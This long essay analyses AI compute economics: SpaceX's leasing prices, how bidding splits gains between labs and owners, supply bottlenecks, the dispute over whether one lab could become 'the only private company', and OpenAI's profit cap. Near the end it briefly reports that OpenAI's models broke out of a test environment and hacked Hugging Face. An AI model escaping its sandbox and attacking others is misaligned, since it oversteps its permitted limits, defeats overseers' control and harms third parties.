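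These prices apply to a small part of the market. Dylan Patel expects most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because most builders will still need a customer before they can borrow.

### How bidding divides the gain

Suppose Lab A can earn $50 million a year from a megawatt and Lab B can earn $45 million. Anyone else can earn $15 million, perhaps by selling access to an open-weight model. Each lab can use up to 1,000 megawatts, and each megawatt costs its owner $12 million a year to provide.

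If only 1,500 megawatts are available, the labs can't both get all they want. Lab B gains from every megawatt it can rent for less than $45 million, so it keeps bidding until the price reaches that level. Lab A rents 1,000 megawatts and Lab B rents the other 500.

If 2,500 megawatts are available, the labs use 2,000 and the owners must rent the other 500 to customers who can pay only $15 million per megawatt. An owner who asked a lab for more would lose the lab to another owner, so the labs pay $15 million per megawatt too.

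| Computing available | Price per megawatt | Owners' profit | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 megawatts | $45 million | $26.4 billion | $4 billion | 0 |
| 1,500 megawatts | $45 million | $49.5 billion | $5 billion | 0 |
| 2,500 megawatts | $15 million | $7.5 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion |

The labs' profits here are before research and other costs. Increasing capacity from 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts raises the combined profit by only a third but cuts the owners' share from 91 per cent to 10 per cent.

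When computing is scarce, Lab A keeps only the difference between what it and Lab B can earn from it. The price-ceiling rule applies here to what a lab pays instead of what it charges. If better models doubled the labs' earnings per megawatt, to $100 million for Lab A and $90 million for Lab B, the price of computing would rise to $90 million per megawatt. Lab A would keep $10 million and the owner of the computing would keep $78 million.

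Real labs do better than this because they bought much of their computing earlier. If Lab A has 800 megawatts under contract at $13 million per megawatt and pays $45 million only for the last 200, its average cost is $19.4 million per megawatt, and it keeps $30.6 million. It loses that advantage when the old contracts expire.

With only two large bidders, each lab also has a reason to order less than it could use. If Lab B asked for only 500 megawatts from the start, the two labs' orders would total the 1,500 megawatts available, and the price could stay near $15 million. Lab B would make $15 billion instead of nothing. But holding back is risky if Lab A could use the computing it buys to build a much better model.

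### Chip and memory makers want a share too

SpaceX has suppliers, and they can see what it charges. Dylan Patel asked why Nvidia wouldn't raise its chip prices once SpaceX was renting out those chips at $40 million per megawatt, and why the memory makers SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung wouldn't then raise theirs. He says memory prices have risen quickly, while TSMC's prices have risen very slowly. Memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023, but they now capture far more of the value from AI than TSMC.

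On the August call, Musk said memory was the main limit on AI computing, with output growing by about 20 per cent a year and demand by 200 per cent or more. SpaceX has also decided to build only with Nvidia's chips. This may help SpaceX get them sooner, but makes it harder to bargain by threatening to use another chip.

Higher equipment prices hurt some data-centre owners much more than others. If equipment costs $50 billion per gigawatt and lasts five years, a 20 per cent price rise adds $2 million per megawatt a year. That matters little to an owner charging $40 million per megawatt a year. But a cloud company that had agreed to supply a lab with computing at $13 million, and hadn't yet bought the chips, could lose most of its profit.

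SpaceX's accounts indicate how much of the money it passes on to suppliers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in its AI business rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. That business includes Grok, the social network X and the coding company Cursor as well as the leases. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction across the whole company. If 86 per cent of that went to AI computing, as in the second quarter, SpaceX spent more than twice as much on AI computing as its AI business took in.

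### How long the shortage could last

Dylan Patel estimates that the world is adding 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026 and will add 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028, and 90 to 100 in 2029.

Chip makers have a strong reason to expand faster than this. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a chip factory and tools costing about $6 billion can produce a gigawatt's worth of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns a lab $50 billion a year, the chips made over five years would bring in $750 billion in that time. That revenue would also have to cover data centres, power, research and many other costs, but it is still far larger than the $6 billion investment.

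Factories can't respond quickly because they depend on a few specialised suppliers. Advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Dylan Patel says Zeiss has only recently accepted that it must make enough mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030, although demand justifies more. He says changes in demand take a long time to reach suppliers at the far end of the supply chain. Data centres also need gas turbines, which are so scarce that some people have bought them just to resell. Local opposition in several American states could slow construction further.

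SpaceX itself could do a lot to end the shortage. xAI opened its first Colossus cluster in 122 days by converting an existing factory, and SpaceX expects to grow from just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to between 5 and 10 a year later, probably nearer 10. At 10 gigawatts, it would supply about a sixth of the computing the world adds in 2027. Musk expects to use only about a tenth of SpaceX's computing to train Grok, which leaves a great deal to rent out and could bring down the price. Dylan Patel estimates that newer chips also do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so useful supply grows faster than capacity in gigawatts.

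### Leases that either side can end

SpaceX could lose the income from Anthropic's and Google's leases before 2029. From 2027, either side can end the Google lease on 90 days' notice, according to Baxtel, and Anthropic's lease has a similar clause. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, points out that SpaceX can take its computing back if it needs it for Grok, but its customers can leave if they find cheaper computing elsewhere.

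If Anthropic had 5 gigawatts of computing and SpaceX took back 600 megawatts, Anthropic would lose 12 per cent of its computing within three months, and a direct competitor would gain it. But SpaceX also needs Anthropic. One customer supplied 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that this was Anthropic.

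Demand showed little sign of falling by late November, when Musk said Google wanted more SpaceX computing (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Musk has an interest in saying so, and the renewals in 2027 will be better evidence.

### The forecast that two labs will use most of the world's AI computing

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing by the end of 2028, because they earn more from it than anyone else and can outbid other users. He estimates they are taking about 30 per cent of new computing in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. If the trend continues, they will take 70 to 80 per cent in 2028. The table uses the middle of each range and assumes the two labs had 4 gigawatts between them at the start of 2026.

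| Year | New computing worldwide | Share taken by the two labs | Their total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | 30% | 13 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 45% | 36 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 70 gigawatts | 75% | 88 gigawatts |

The world would then have a little over 200 gigawatts, and the two labs would have less than half of that power. They would pass half of the world's computing capacity only because most of their chips would be new. If chips installed from 2026 onwards do four times as much work per watt as older ones, the labs would have about 52 per cent. The forecast depends heavily on 2028, because if the labs' share of new computing stays at 45 per cent that year, they end up with 39 per cent of capacity.

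It also counts computing that the labs don't own or rent. When Amazon runs Claude for its own cloud customers, for example, Dylan Patel counts those machines as Anthropic's.

Even at $13 million per megawatt, the labs would need more than $1.1 trillion a year in revenue to pay for 88 gigawatts, over six times what businesses now spend on generative AI. Dylan Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 per cent of the computing. At those prices, all 88 gigawatts would cost $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell that much computing at any price the labs could afford.

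Dylan Patel sees delays to new models as the main threat to his forecast. Both labs had held back models for safety reasons by August. If rivals catch up during such delays, the labs will earn less per megawatt and lose their advantage in bidding. Higher interest rates or limits on data centres could also slow the labs down.

Having most of the computing might not give labs a comparable lead in model quality, either. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, yet the best Chinese open models trail American ones by only a few months. If Chinese labs can stay this close with so little computing, OpenAI and Anthropic could spend trillions on computing without being able to charge much more for their models.

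### What labs can do about high computing prices

The labs could own more of their computing. OpenAI is designing its own chips, and Anthropic is buying Google's TPU chips and installing them with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy chips and equip data centres that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so equipping data centres will require far more capital than Anthropic has spent so far.

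Owning equipment can be much cheaper than renting it, even for a company that has to borrow at very high rates. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic would pay 20 per cent interest to build its own capacity rather than rent it from SpaceX at $50 million per megawatt. If it borrowed $50 billion for a gigawatt of equipment and repaid the loan in equal instalments over five years, it would pay about $17 million per megawatt a year at 20 per cent interest, or $12.5 million at 8 per cent. The building and electricity would be extra.

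But a lab that buys equipment also takes on risk. If its sales fell, it could end a lease with SpaceX within three months, but it would have to keep repaying a loan on chips it owned for years. Long contracts at fixed prices carry a similar risk, and Anthropic has already committed to about $900 billion of future spending.

Labs can also look for more sellers. Meta, like SpaceX, has built a great deal of computing capacity without lining up customers first, and in July it was in talks to lease some to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If both companies have spare capacity, Anthropic can use an offer from one to bargain with the other. But Meta will rent out its capacity only while that earns more than using it for its own models and advertising.

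### Google's advantage, and its limits

Google makes that choice on a larger scale, because it works in every layer of the industry. If Google can earn $30 million by using a megawatt for Gemini and Anthropic will pay $40 million for it, Google makes more by renting it out. If Gemini improves and can earn $50 million, Google can keep the next megawatt. OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn much from computing when their own models do badly, because they have little of it to rent.

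Yet Google paid SpaceX's highest price. Owning data centres didn't protect it from high prices when demand for Gemini grew faster than it could build. It had also promised a lot of computing to others, including Anthropic, and might have had to break those contracts to use that computing itself. But Google pays the high price on only a few hundred megawatts, and it can give up the lease once its own new data centres are ready.

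### Suppliers that finance their customers

Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, which slightly reduces their incentive to overcharge it. If a supplier that owns 10 per cent of a lab raises the lab's bill by $1 billion, it gains $1 billion in rent but loses $100 million through its share of the lab's profit, a net gain of $900 million. A supplier's stake would have to be very large to protect a lab from high prices.

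Some of the money from such investments may also come back to the supplier as sales. Nvidia, for example, has invested in Reflection, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which buys them from Nvidia. This isn't necessarily a problem, since manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy their products. But if Reflection failed, Nvidia could lose its investment and some of its sales at the same time.

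Companies are borrowing to pay for a growing part of the construction. The largest cloud companies used to build data centres with their own cash, but Dylan Patel says in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they now spend all of that cash and that most of them also borrow.

Dylan Patel's firm forecasts about $11 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2024 and 2029, with about $5 trillion of it financed by debt. In the second quarter, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds with an average life of 11.7 years, although customers can end its largest leases on 90 days' notice. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

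If lenders became cautious while demand for AI was still growing, builders would delay new data centres, the shortage would last longer, and SpaceX could keep charging high prices. But if lenders pulled back because the labs' sales had disappointed, SpaceX could lose its tenants just as borrowing became harder.

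## The dispute over whether one lab could become the only private company

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Nobody has produced a recording or a named witness, and Anthropic denies the claim. The idea still matters because a lab with no rivals would escape nearly all the pressures on prices and profits that other labs face.

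### What Baker and Anthropic said

Baker runs the investment firm Atreides Management. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* reports that Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called Baker's statement "completely false". Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", then said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. He thought they believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements.

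Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei then replied to Baker at length on X. David Sacks, a host of All-In and President Trump's former AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei never directly addressed the reported remark.

There is little reason to believe the remark was made. Baker's sources are anonymous and may all have heard it from the same person, and Baker didn't defend the claim after Douglas denied it. The denials don't prove much either, since Douglas and de Marigny work for Anthropic and can't have heard every private conversation.

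Amodei's reply was mainly about regulation. Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading labs and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. But he agreed that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing and data. Kahn reports that Amodei considers this very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist.

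Whether regulation would protect a leading lab depends on how heavily its costs fall on smaller competitors. If safety testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would pay half. Exempting small companies would remove that problem, but a start-up would still have to comply once it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

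Amodei has often said that he dislikes the concentration of power in AI. In a 2025 interview, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025). In September 2026 he said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that the government and the public needed a stake in it (Rupar, 2026). These are statements about what Amodei wants, and he could still think one lab might end up dominant.

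### How a small lead could become dominance

The argument for a single dominant lab starts with a small lead that grows because the lab's models help its researchers build better models, which speed up the research further. The lab then stops selling its best models so that rivals can't use or copy them. Finally, it enters other industries, where its AI can do the work more cheaply than the companies already there.

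There is good evidence that this process has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to the newsletter kenhuangus. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. According to notes on the essay by jc-aiwiki, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast.

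Writing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to writing code and half to choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If the coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 56 per cent as long as before, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The amount of machine-written code is also a poor measure of progress, because engineers may accept more code than they need.

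Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is much weaker at choosing research goals than at carrying them out. The company describes three possible futures: progress levels off, AI keeps speeding up research while people set the direction of the research, or AI builds its successors without human help. It thinks the second of these is the most likely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there is a more than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

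Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. He reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop" in this way. This undercuts the idea that Anthropic expects to become the only private company, because the warning implies that Anthropic thinks a rival could win.

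### When a lead grows and when it doesn't

A lab that is always three months ahead gets further ahead in ability only if progress is speeding up. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to double the ability of its AI, and a rival follows the same path three months later. The table shows the leader's ability as a multiple of the rival's in three cases: each further doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the same time, or 20 per cent less.

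| Doublings the leader has completed | Progress slows down | Progress is steady | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 15.5 |

With steady progress, the leader stays 19 per cent ahead however powerful AI becomes. When progress speeds up, the same three-month lead becomes a larger and larger advantage, because the leader fits several doublings into those three months. In that column, the fifteenth doubling comes within five years, and the next takes less than two weeks. No lab could build chips or run large experiments that quickly, so the leader would slow down before it got that far ahead.

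Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country with an early lead can end up producing nearly all of the world's output without taking anything from anyone else. A company could in principle do the same. If a lab's output rose to $1,000 trillion a year while everyone else's stayed at today's $110 trillion, the lab would produce 90 per cent of the total, but every other company could still be in business. The claim that a lab could become the only private company is therefore much stronger than the claim that it could dominate the economy, because the lab would also have to buy the other companies or drive them out.

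The idea of a growing lead conflicts with the argument that self-improvement makes labs equal, but both could be right at different times. A leader might pull away while large improvements remain to be found, then lose its advantage once the easy ones are gone and rivals have found them too.

### Moving computing from customers to research

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that a lab now uses about 50 per cent of its computing for experiments, 10 per cent for developing the models it will release, and 40 per cent for customers. He expects the customers' share to shrink over time, even as each megawatt used for them earns more, because labs think the same megawatt is worth more in research.

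Dwarkesh Patel asked how a lab would defend this to its shareholders. In his example, a lab has 20 gigawatts of computing and could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it uses to serve customers. Moving another tenth of its computing to research would therefore give up $200 billion a year in revenue. Nearly all of that would have been profit, because the lab pays for the computing either way.

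That could still be a good investment. At a required return of 8 per cent, the extra research pays off if it raises profits by $16 billion a year forever. But if rivals match the improvement after four months, the research has to bring in an extra $200 billion within those four months. Moving computing to research only makes commercial sense if the resulting lead lasts, or if the lab would otherwise lose its customers.

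Dylan Patel says the shift toward research has already begun. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose much faster than its computing capacity. Since then, its capacity has kept growing while its revenue growth has levelled off, so he infers that a larger share of new capacity goes to research. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, because its revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter. But Anthropic also cut prices, paid for expensive short-term leases and released models that some users disliked, and any of these could have lowered the figure.

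A lab can't take this very far while it depends on customers for money. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, and internal research doesn't bring in the cash to pay them. Dylan Patel himself says that labs serve so many customers to pay for more training. The lab would also learn less from a model that only its own staff could use. He and Dwarkesh Patel both expect models to learn from the work they do for customers, which would help the lab with the most users.

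The lab could replace some of those sales by going into business for itself. Dylan Patel imagines a trading firm such as Jane Street making $200 million a year from a megawatt of computing for which it pays Anthropic $100 million. If Anthropic did the trading, it could keep the $200 million. But if it traded half as well as Jane Street, it would earn no more than it does from selling the computing, and it would have to hire traders, obtain licences and risk its own money. Profits from trading also shrink as firms use more computing for it, so a method that works with a few megawatts might earn very little with a thousand.

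Dwarkesh Patel argues that the leading labs will grow more powerful even without self-improving AI. He estimates that the number of AI workers a lab can run is rising about tenfold a year, because the lab has more computing power and each worker needs less of it. At that rate, if OpenAI has the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026, it would have 10 billion in 2029, more than the number of people on Earth. He acknowledges that today's AI workers would not fully replace people. But even if they became that good, the lab's income would not grow in proportion to their number, because ten billion new workers would lower the price of their work. Competition between two labs would lower it much further.

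### From $81 billion to $10 trillion in 13 quarters

Mowshowitz gives an early figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, up 45 per cent in three months and slightly below the total it later filed. That is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Since sales were growing throughout the quarter, the run rate at the end was probably nearer $81 billion. If growth continued at 45 per cent a quarter,

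*run rate after n quarters = $81 billion × 1.45ⁿ*

After 13 quarters, at the end of 2029, the run rate would be $10.1 trillion, about 9 per cent of today's world output. The calculation shows how quickly a constant growth rate adds up, but it isn't a forecast, because companies' growth rates fall as they get larger. Anthropic's has already fallen sharply from the quarter before. The result changes enormously if growth slows even a little:

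| Quarterly growth, starting at 45 per cent | Run rate after 13 quarters |
|---|---|
| Stays at 45 per cent | $10.1 trillion |
| Falls by a tenth of its level each quarter | $1.5 trillion |
| Falls by a fifth of its level each quarter | $0.5 trillion |

In the last row, the growth rate is still 36 per cent in the second quarter and 29 per cent in the third, which would be high for almost any other company. But the final figure is about a twentieth of the one in the first row.

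Anthropic's own forecast is far lower than the first row. Benzinga reported that the company expected revenue of $190 to $200 billion in 2028. Growth of 45 per cent a quarter would produce about $1.2 trillion that year, six times as much. Anthropic may have raised its forecast since the summer, when it was made, but it is very unlikely to have raised it sixfold.

There wouldn't be enough computing capacity either. At $50 million of revenue for each megawatt that serves customers, earning $10 trillion would take 200 gigawatts. If Anthropic still used 60 per cent of its computing for research, it would need a total of 500 gigawatts. By Dylan Patel's estimates, the world will have about 300 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Anthropic would have to earn several times as much from each megawatt, which would require a large and lasting lead.

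Customers would also need enough reason to pay. According to Fortune, Anthropic puts its total addressable market (all the spending it could in theory compete for) at $30 trillion. Revenue of $10 trillion would be a third of even that figure, which is a sales pitch to investors and not a prediction.

### Rivals, copying and harder research

The leading labs are only weeks or months apart, and all of them want to use AI to improve AI. On 11 November, OpenAI published an account of how AI is speeding up its research (Willison, 2026). If several labs' systems start improving themselves within weeks of each other, a lead can grow only if progress speeds up a great deal before any rival finds a better method or obtains more computing power.

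Keeping a model private prevents distillation, but rivals can still learn a lot. Researchers change jobs, suppliers know how much computing each lab has, and merely knowing that a method works can save a rival months of failed experiments. Someone could also steal the model itself by copying the file. If a rival got a stolen copy of the leader's best model every year, the leader could never be more than about a year ahead.

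Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could supply those researchers, so progress needn't slow if the supply of AI research grows faster than the problems get harder. But if making AI twice as good doubles the research it can do, and the next doubling takes three times as much research, progress slows even though the AI keeps improving.

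Computing power is a separate limit on research. Dylan Patel estimates that the first and largest stage of training Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when Anthropic had far more computing power than that. Most of the rest went to testing ideas. If a lab had ten times as many AI researchers but the same computing power for experiments, each researcher would have a tenth as much. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but they would still have to wait for results.

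Anthropic is more optimistic. It says that "compute multipliers", improvements that let the same chips do more, build on one another. In a passage Willison quotes, it expects Claude to discover them "entirely by itself", so that their number grows faster and faster. That would loosen the limit on experiments, because a lab whose methods became twice as efficient could run twice as many. It isn't clear how many such improvements remain.

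### Work that AI can't speed up

Even a lab with the best AI depends on work that its AI can't do. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good we become at everything else.

Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, with $60 going to office work and $40 to physical work. If AI does the office work for $1, the service costs $41, and AI makes up only 2 per cent of the cost. As long as labs compete on price, the more cheaply AI does the work, the smaller its share. But a lab with no competitors could charge nearly $60 for the office work, because customers would otherwise pay people that much to do it. Bottlenecks like the physical work would therefore still let a monopolist earn a great deal, though it couldn't collect the $40 spent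 on that work.

Robots could eventually do the physical work too, but a lab would have to build them, along with factories, mines and power stations. That would be slower than distributing software, which can reach every customer in a day, because a factory takes years to build.

Laws and institutions also cause delays. If a new drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials and approvals, and AI cuts the research to one month, the drug still takes more than six years. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. Anthropic could design a thousand drugs and still have to wait for trials and approvals. Existing drug companies know how to run trials and have relationships with hospitals, so Anthropic might find it easier to work with them than to replace them.

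Some customers will also want a person to do the work. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a court needs a judge people can hold responsible. Rich customers may pay more for human performers or waiters because machines have made everything else cheap. Such work could become a large part of the economy if AI makes people richer, and a lab couldn't take it over by making better models.

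### How large a company can get

AI could change what keeps one company from doing everything. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a company grows until managing one more activity in-house costs as much as buying it from someone else. Managers can pay attention to only so many things, so large companies become slow and wasteful. AI managers might remove much of this limit. A lab could run thousands of copies of its best AI manager, and each could read every report in the company.

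But AI would also make it cheaper to buy from outsiders. Suppose a company can buy a service for $100 plus $10 spent on finding a supplier, negotiating and checking the work. Doing the work in-house would cost $100 plus $15 for management, so the company buys. If AI cuts the management cost to $3 and the cost of dealing with a supplier to $2, the company still buys. AI could therefore produce either giant companies or many small ones that trade through their agents, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

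The economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that a company that owned everything would struggle to work out which of its activities were making money. It would have nobody left to trade with, so there would be no market prices for steel, machines or land. Dylan Patel, by contrast, says that market economies have grown faster because they spread out decisions, but that AI may make centralised control more efficient.

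A powerful AI could plan much better than a human manager. It might estimate prices from detailed data, or make its divisions bid against each other. But copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a company that owned everything would have no competitors whose results could reveal them. It therefore seems much more plausible that one lab could own several large industries than that it could run the whole economy well.

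Dylan Patel nonetheless says that "every force is screeching towards centralization". He thinks Baker's story spread because it follows from the belief that AI will improve itself and that the labs make the best use of computing. The one thing he finds encouraging is that Anthropic's customers still keep most of the value its models create. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that this can't last if labs get more from their computing by using it themselves, and Dylan Patel agreed. They therefore disagree with the labs' sceptics mostly about how useful computing will be inside a lab compared with everywhere else, and no lab publishes the figures needed to settle that.

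### Governments that would not allow it

A government can stop a lab's business quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in response. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it led the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost and whether Britain needs more AI of its own.

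A lab on its way to dominance would probably meet resistance at home and abroad. Other countries wouldn't want to depend on a single foreign company for most of their labour, and they could ban it, tax it or pay for a rival. The lab also depends on governments to enforce its contracts, protect its data centres and let it connect to the power grid.

States have dismantled enormous companies before. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (2026) presents a historian's case for treating the British East India Company's end as a precedent for large technology companies. The company had its own army and ruled much of India, but the British government took over its territories in 1858. But this came 85 years after Parliament started to regulate the company in 1773, and the company ruled millions of people in the meantime. If a lab's lead grew as fast as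 the right-hand column of the doubling table, a government would have perhaps two or three years to act.

A government might also prefer to keep a dominant lab and control it. Baker described a future in which only Anthropic and the US government decide who can use the most powerful AI. Such a lab could have no private rivals, but it is doubtful that it would count as a private company, because it would need permission to sell and the government could set its prices, as it does for electricity companies. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Amodei favours joint governance over control by the government alone.

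### What labs lose when they hold models back

Labs have already started to hold back their best models, but for safety rather than to gain a lead. After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, Kahn reports. It also judged that Astra, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI wasn't using Astra widely even inside the company, and that Anthropic was also holding back a model. In late September, OpenAI shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

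Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

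A lab trying to outgrow all others would do the reverse, withholding the model from the public while immediately using it for research. The 14-day wait and OpenAI's limits on its own use of Astra both slow that down, but two weeks is short. If the pause on releases lasted for months, whatever the reason, Anthropic's researchers would have a model that rivals could neither buy nor copy.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also loses very little of its technical lead.

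Holding back a finished model can cost much more. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, argues that a lab earns back the cost of a model only during the short time before competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of that time. The model in the distillation example brought in $2 billion during a four-month lead. A six-week delay that rivals don't share would cut this to $1.25 billion, a loss of more than a third. With a 12-month lead, the same delay would cut revenue by an eighth.

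If every lab waits six weeks, the leader's four months start later, and it loses little more than the interest on its money. This helps explain why Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's prospectus rules out slowing down alone.

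Dylan Patel thinks current restrictions slow American labs much more than they slow Chinese developers of open-weight models. A long pause by one lab would therefore help its rivals commercially, even if its unreleased model was the best in the world.

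## OpenAI's profit cap and other claims on the profits

A lab can dominate its market and still owe most of its profit to someone other than its shareholders. Suppose competition holds one lab's profit to $10 billion a year, while another lab earns $200 billion but owes $190 billion of it to a charity or a government. Each lab's shareholders get $10 billion. The first lab's customers keep the other $190 billion through lower prices, but the second lab still dominates its market, and the charity or government decides how to spend the $190 billion.

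OpenAI created a claim of this kind in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised any profit above the cap to a charity. It removed the cap in 2025.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon needed billions of dollars for computing. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company in which outsiders could invest for a limited return. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

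In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment reaches its cap at $1 billion. Suppose the investment entitles its owner to 1 per cent of everything OpenAI pays out.

| Total OpenAI pays out | 1 per cent of it | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
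| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap doesn't reduce the investor's payout in an ordinary success, but it takes away nearly all of it in an extreme one. Suppose the investor sees a 10 per cent chance of the first row, a 1 per cent chance of the last, and otherwise expects nothing. The average payout is $1.05 billion without the cap and $60 million with it. The investor gives up 94 per cent of the expected payout but still expects six times the original $10 million. A company could therefore use a cap to promise a charity most of the profits from transformative AI without scaring investors away.

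The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years, and an investment that grew by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach the cap.

OpenAI also warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An investor could in principle collect the full $1 billion after AI had made most goods nearly free.

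### The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), it wasn't part of the first round, so the cap of 100 times the investment didn't apply to it. Its returns were still capped, however. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, but only technology short of AGI, which limited how long Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's inventions.

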